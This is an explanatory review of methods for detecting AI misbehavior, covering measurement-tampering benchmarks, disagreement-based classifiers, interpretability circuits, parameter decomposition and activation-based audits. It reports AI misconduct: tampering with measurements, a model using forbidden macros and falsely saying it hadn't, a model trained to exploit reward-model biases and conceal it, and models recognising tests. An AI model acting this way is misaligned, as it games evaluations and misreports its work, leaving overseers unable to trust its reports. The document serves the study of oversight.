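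The bound has to hold because ACE always selects its full quota. If the concepts disagree on 250 of the 1,000 cases, classifiers that have learned both concepts perfectly will put 100 of those cases at the top, and their loss will be zero. If the concepts disagree on only 60, the top 100 must include 40 cases on which the correct answers agree. Training would then penalize perfect classifiers for agreeing on those 40 and push them away from the correct concepts. Daniels and colleagues proved that the correct pair of concepts achieves the lowest possible disagreement loss if and only if the bound for each group is no higher than the group's true share.

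This guarantee is limited, because other pairs may achieve an equally low loss. For example, a bound of zero is always valid, but ACE then selects nothing, and both classifiers can learn the same wrong concept. The bound should therefore be as high as possible without exceeding the true rate. ACE also selects within small batches of data, so some batches may contain too few real disagreements even when the bound holds overall. In most experiments, Daniels and colleagues raised the bound gradually from zero, which helped most when the final bound was too high.

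### Two earlier methods

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains classifiers to give statistically independent answers on unlabeled data. They chose independence rather than disagreement alone because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on everything but rely on the same feature. After training, a person labels a few of the cases on which the classifiers differ most and keeps the classifier that gets the most right. If one has learned to recognize cows and the other grass, a single labeled picture of a cow in the desert can show which to keep.

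But independence also determines how often the classifiers disagree. If two independent concepts are true in fractions a and b of cases, they disagree in a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b of them. In Redwood's untrusted vault programs, the diamond is safe in about 40% of cases and all the measurements are positive in 50%. Independent classifiers with those rates would disagree half the time, while the true concepts disagree only a tenth of the time.

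*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a stricter method, D-BAT. It trains one model normally, then trains a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on all the unlabeled data. Pagliardini and colleagues trained the models one after the other because training them together was unstable. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, the chance of disagreement in either direction is 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66, and D-BAT would push it toward 1 whether or not the true concepts disagree there. According to Daniels and colleagues, D-BAT's disagreement loss favors the correct concepts only if the mix rate is exactly 1.

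Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with complete spurious correlations, varying the mix rate. ACE did better than the others when its bound on the mix rate held and was fairly close to the true rate. They also tested an easier case, the standard version of the Waterbirds image dataset, in which most but not all of the labeled waterbirds and land birds appear against their usual backgrounds. The table shows accuracy in percent when the classifiers had only bird labels. The worst group is the combination of bird and background on which a method was least accurate.

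| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |

ACE's lead over DivDis on birds is too small to mean much given the spread in results, but ACE learned the rival concept, the background, far better. This matters because the aim is to offer a person two clean concepts to choose between. D-BAT did badly partly because its first model learned a mixture of bird and background. When Daniels and colleagues gave D-BAT separate labels for the background, its average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%.

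The choice of bound made a large difference. With a bound of 0.1, ACE did worse than DivDis on birds. The figures also relied on labeled test data, which a real user would have little of. The company Aligned AI partly funded the work, and the paper discloses a pending patent, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

### The tampering test

Daniels and colleagues then tried ACE on two of Redwood's four datasets, using CodeGen-350M for the vault programs and Pythia-1B for the stories. They ran each method with eight random seeds. They used the trusted data as the labeled set and the untrusted data as the unlabeled set, with about 10% fake positives.

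In these datasets, tampering can make a missing diamond look safe, but it never makes a safe diamond look missing. ACE therefore needed only group (0,1), in which the first classifier predicts that the diamond is missing and the second predicts that the measurements will show a diamond. This also meant nobody had to label untrusted cases to find out which classifier had learned the intended concept.

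Probing for evidence of tampering did best on both datasets, scoring 0.985 on the vault programs and 0.961 on the stories. ACE scored within 0.01 of probing on the vault programs. It was further behind on the stories, but still did much better than the simple baselines. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets, but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

These rankings deserve some caution. The winning method scored 0.961 on the stories here, compared with 0.86 in Redwood's own tests. Daniels and colleagues suspected small differences in how they trained the underlying model, and warned against comparing the two sets of results directly. If such details can change a score by 0.1, a gap of 0.01 between methods is weak evidence that one is better. ACE also had a favorable setting, because its bound of 0.1 was about equal to the true share of fake positives, which nobody would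 know in practice.

The best argument for ACE is that it needs less information. Probing for evidence of tampering requires training a probe on cases in which the measurements contradict one another. An AI whose tampering always fully succeeded would leave no such cases. ACE uses only the inputs, not the untrusted measurements, so it could in principle still work.

The experiment didn't test this advantage directly, because both datasets contained failed attempts. The benchmark's detectors also build on a model that has already learned to predict the untrusted measurements, so ACE seems to have avoided those measurements only in the detection step. A better test would remove every contradictory case before any training. Results on Redwood's other two datasets would also be informative, since those datasets lack clear traces of failed tampering and Redwood's own methods struggled on them,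 but Daniels and colleagues did not report any.

### When classifiers disagree about the wrong thing

Daniels and colleagues proposed a way to choose the bound without labels. As the bound rises, ACE's loss should stay roughly constant until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then increase. One can therefore train with many bounds and keep the highest that doesn't noticeably increase the loss on held-out data. The method gave a very strong signal on artificial image datasets and a moderately strong one on more realistic ones. But they chose the cutoff for "noticeably" knowing the true mix rates and test results, and called that choice somewhat ad hoc. The method also takes many training runs.

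Even with a good bound, the classifiers may disagree about the wrong thing, because they can satisfy ACE by disagreeing over any feature that doesn't hurt their accuracy on the labeled data. In the vault dataset, the untrusted programs use kinds of actions that never appear in the trusted ones. A classifier could learn to output "no" whenever a program contains one of these actions, whether or not the action affects the diamond. Daniels and colleagues suggested penalizing differences between the network's representations of trusted and untrusted data, but left this for future work.

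It is also unclear how far the results extend to stronger systems. CodeGen-350M and Pythia-1B have only about 350 million and 1 billion parameters, and people or scripts designed the tampering in the datasets. No AI had learned to tamper for a reward or had an incentive to evade the detector. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* proposes testing detectors on systems trained to avoid actions that the detectors would flag. Such a test would show whether ACE's classifiers can still find a useful disagreement when the AI is trying to make real and fake successes look alike.

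## What can interpretability show about whether a model is misbehaving?

The detectors described so far can flag a case without anyone knowing what the model is doing. Interpretability research tries to find out by identifying the parts of a network that produce a behavior. Its results can support three claims, each harder to establish than the last: that a method has found some structure in the network, that the network uses this structure, and that knowing about it helps people catch misbehavior better than simpler methods would. In the vault example, a researcher might find a pattern of activations that appears whenever someone has fooled the cameras. But the model might not use this pattern to predict the footage, and even if it does, comparing the two cameras might catch just as many robbers.

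### Circuits in Gemma 9B

Daniels-Koch argued about these gaps in January 2025, in the comments on a post about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behavior. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits made of SAE features in a Google language model with 9 billion parameters.

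An earlier method needed three SAEs at every layer, or 240 for a model with 80 layers. Caples and colleagues used only four, placed about ten layers apart on the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. They then trained a mask, which switches each feature on or off, to keep few features on while preserving the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. A feature that is off is set to its average value.

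They judged a circuit partly by its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that the circuit achieves on its own:

faithfulness = m(circuit) / m(full model).

Here m is the gap between the scores for the right and the wrong answer. If the gap is 4.0 for the full model and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. One of their circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features.

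High faithfulness doesn't show that the model uses the circuit, because training the mask could combine features that do the task in a way the model never does. A completeness test checks for this by removing the circuit from the full model and measuring how much performance drops. If the circuit contains everything the model relies on, m should fall to zero, the level expected from guessing between the two answers. This happened with a 55-feature circuit for choosing between singular and plural verbs. Caples and colleagues also removed five random sets of 14 features from both the circuit and the full model, and performance mostly changed by similar amounts in both.

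Such scores can still mislead. The earlier method added back whatever information an SAE failed to capture. A worse SAE left more information in this uninterpretable remainder, so the circuit needed fewer features to reach the same faithfulness and looked better. Caples and colleagues excluded the remainder.

Their best evidence came from a coding task. Gemma reads a Python dictionary of names and ages, then a line that looks up a name, and has to predict an error message if the name isn't a key. The circuit depended on features that respond to repeated words, wherever the repetition occurs. Caples and colleagues swapped the names and ages, so looking up "Ethan" should have caused an error even though "Ethan" still appeared in the dictionary. Gemma gave only a 7.8% probability to the start of the error message and 66% to a digit. The circuit had let them predict a mistake on a new kind of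 input, which is good evidence that the model uses that circuit.

### What Daniels-Koch asked for, and what he took back

Daniels-Koch criticized a post that used learned masks on SAE features to find circuits. He believed it was the first work to do this and to report completeness for the resulting circuits. But an earlier paper, which the post didn't cite, had already used learned masks to find circuits, so he thought the claimed innovation was smaller than it looked. He also objected that the post didn't compare its four SAEs with a finer-grained set or apply the method to a practical task. More broadly, he thought this kind of work remixed existing tools without addressing the field's core questions.

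Caples and colleagues agreed with him that the comparison was missing. They pointed out that finding the dictionary bug was a small practical application, and they planned another test, on removing gender bias.

Daniels-Koch then withdrew two of his criticisms. He accepted that debugging the dictionary task was clearly an application, and that scaling SAE circuits to large models had been an open challenge. He said he had been looking for something that "beats existing non-interp baselines on a task", but now thought this was probably too high a bar for an incremental paper. It does seem too high for a progress report on scaling, but it is the right bar for a claim about catching misbehavior, because an auditor wants the method that works best, whether or not it looks inside the model.

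He still objected to skipping layers. The post's argument was that later layers get all their information through the residual stream, and he found this rather trivial. He imagined training a single SAE on the final layer. With all its features included, it would reproduce the model's behavior almost perfectly but give almost no insight into how the model computed those features. He thought crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but read several layers at once, were a more promising compromise.

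Caples and colleagues agreed that their circuits could miss how or when the model computes something. They thought it was still useful to know which representations matter at each checkpoint, and proposed training future SAEs on the change between two checkpoints instead of the running total. For anomaly detection, the missing steps may be the important ones, because an honest prediction and a fooled one could both lead to the same "diamond on camera" feature by layer 20 and differ only in how the model computed it.

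Peer review is supposed to catch missing citations and comparisons. Daniels-Koch has argued that weak review in machine learning discourages rigorous analysis of safety research and erodes trust in the field. In his view, the old system relied on word of mouth and researchers' concern for their academic reputations, which works among hundreds of researchers but not thousands. He suggested that reviewers and the area chairs who oversee them rate other reviewers, and that conferences publish each reviewer's overall rating while keeping individual reviews anonymous. One commenter saw no reason for academics to adopt a second reputation system or to rate each other honestly. Daniels-Koch conceded that getting them to care about a new measure would be hard.

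### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

He was much more enthusiastic about attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Commenting on Apollo Research's announcement of its method, he called APD the most exciting interpretability work since SAEs.

SAEs describe activations, which change with every input. APD instead splits the network's weights θ, which stay fixed after training, into a sum of components:

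θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Ideally, each component is one mechanism, such as the one for recalling that the sky is blue, even if it is spread over several layers. The components have to add up to the original weights. The network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple, which in practice means its weight matrices have low rank. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network again on that input with only the most important components and penalizes any change in the output.

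Apollo Research tested APD on three toy models whose mechanisms it already knew. APD largely recovered the mechanisms, but it mixed some of them together. It also needed a lot of tuning and was too fragile to use on large language models. By May 2026, a successor method had decomposed a small language model.

Apollo planned to replace APD's gradient estimates with trained masks. Daniels-Koch worried that this could lead APD to learn mechanisms that don't correspond to the model's own, as circuit methods sometimes do. He expected tests on practical tasks to eventually resolve the question.

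One of the developers replied that APD's definition of an inactive component is much stricter. The output must stay the same at every point as the inactive components are gradually turned down, in any order, and not only when all of them are off. Suppose one component adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Switching both off leaves the output unchanged, so an ordinary mask could discard them. But turning down just one changes the output, so APD counts both as active.

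This would help with the blind spot in Daniels-Koch's own anomaly detection scheme, which ignored interference that the network cancels out. Under the stricter definition, the explanation would have to include both the interference and the canceling, so a detector could flag a change in either. The reply was theoretical, however, because the experiments had used gradients, not trained masks.

Daniels-Koch himself suggested using APD for anomaly detection. He said it seemed great for this and mapped naturally onto surprise accounting, and that he had been vaguely trying to find a method like it. A detector could record which components the model needs on trusted data and flag cases where it needs others. The developer said he would be excited to see APD used this way.

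### Auditors with and without a view inside

In 2025, some test models provided the kind of comparison Daniels-Koch had asked for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known quirk, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Some had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, and others gave risky financial advice or hid a secret word.

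They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words):

δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before).

They then looked up which words this difference corresponded to, and added it to the model's activations to see how its answers changed. For one model trained on false baking facts, the words included "culinary". With the difference added, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced instructions for baking a cake.

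An auditor based on GPT-5 used these results to guess what each model's training had been about. The table compares this auditor with the best auditor that could only talk to the models.

| Auditor | Identified the broad objective | Identified specific details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Conversation only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

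The models also use the structure the method finds. When Minder and colleagues replaced this part of a fine-tuned model's activations with the same part of the original model's, the fine-tuned model got worse at predicting text like its fine-tuning data.

But these models may be unrealistically easy to audit. All of a model's training examples share a subject, so it can reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time, even on unrelated text. Adding one unrelated example for every ten on the subject weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of both, no auditor averaged more than 2 out of 5, roughly the grade for identifying the broad objective. Some of this drop may have occurred because the added data also made the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, learn the false facts less well. Still, ordinary chat training left few or no readable traces, so a method that does well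 on narrowly trained models could do much worse on a model that picked up a hidden goal during broad training.

### Turning activations into text

Anthropic has used a different method in audits of its own models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, so a good description has to carry the information in the original. The trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

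Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, and many contain false claims about the text the model has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in general themes and in claims that recur across tokens, and check them by other means. In one check, they took a description of Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit" and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse". They reconstructed the activation from each version and steered the model using the difference between the two. This worked about half the time, which suggests that the model uses at least some of what the descriptions capture.

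In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro, though its instructions forbade them, and added a line saying it hadn't. The method's descriptions supported the accusation that the model was being deceptive, because they referred to misleading a grader, which the model's output never mentioned.

The method can also weaken the case that a model misbehaved. Opus 4.6 once gave 491 as the answer to a sum after a rigged tool returned 492, and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. A separate analysis found that the model had already worked out 491 itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

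They also compared tools on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes. It was also trained to hide this behavior. An auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded if it established that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon. Auditors with the text descriptions could succeed without seeing any training data, and the descriptions also helped auditors who could search all of it. SAEs did not reliably help in either case. When auditors could search only the pretraining documents, ordinary search worked well and the descriptions gave no further benefit.

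This is good evidence that the tool can beat simpler methods when the revealing documents are unavailable or hard to find. But it comes from a single test model, and the researchers had changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. That change was reasonable, but it favors tools that read those internals.

### Why a clean audit is weaker evidence

Google DeepMind aims to use interpretability to find evidence that a model is misbehaving in a specific way, not to prove that it is safe. This is more achievable because people can check a specific claim of misbehavior, whereas an audit that finds nothing gives them no lead to follow. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and interpretability evidence suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Anthropic's researchers to search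 the training data, where they found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers.

Positive findings can also be wrong. In 2026, Daniels, Moodley, Marlin and Lindner found that audits can be led to confident wrong answers, whether they use only a model's outputs (black-box) or also its internals (white-box).

A made-up example shows why the asymmetry remains. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden goal, and an audit wrongly flags 2% of the others. If the audit catches 90% of the models with hidden goals, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to about 1%. If it catches only 30%, a clean result lowers the probability to about 7%. In both cases, a flag raises the probability above 60%.

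The catch rate is also hard to measure, because auditors can measure it only on models known to have a hidden goal, and these are usually models that researchers made themselves. Minder and colleagues give reason to think that some of these models are too easy to catch. A capable model trying to conceal its goal would presumably be harder.

Even without such a model, a tool can miss what an auditor is looking for. In the reward-model test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got descriptions that mentioned reward models from a layer just before the middle of the network, but not from a layer two-thirds of the way through. An auditor who had chosen the later layer would have missed the most direct clue.

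They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized a test without saying so, because a model may behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it. They read 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, but more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said it might be in a test. But on an evaluation that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's own words did. The answers were thousands of tokens long, and the 50 sampled tokens mostly missed the passages where the model said it suspected a test.
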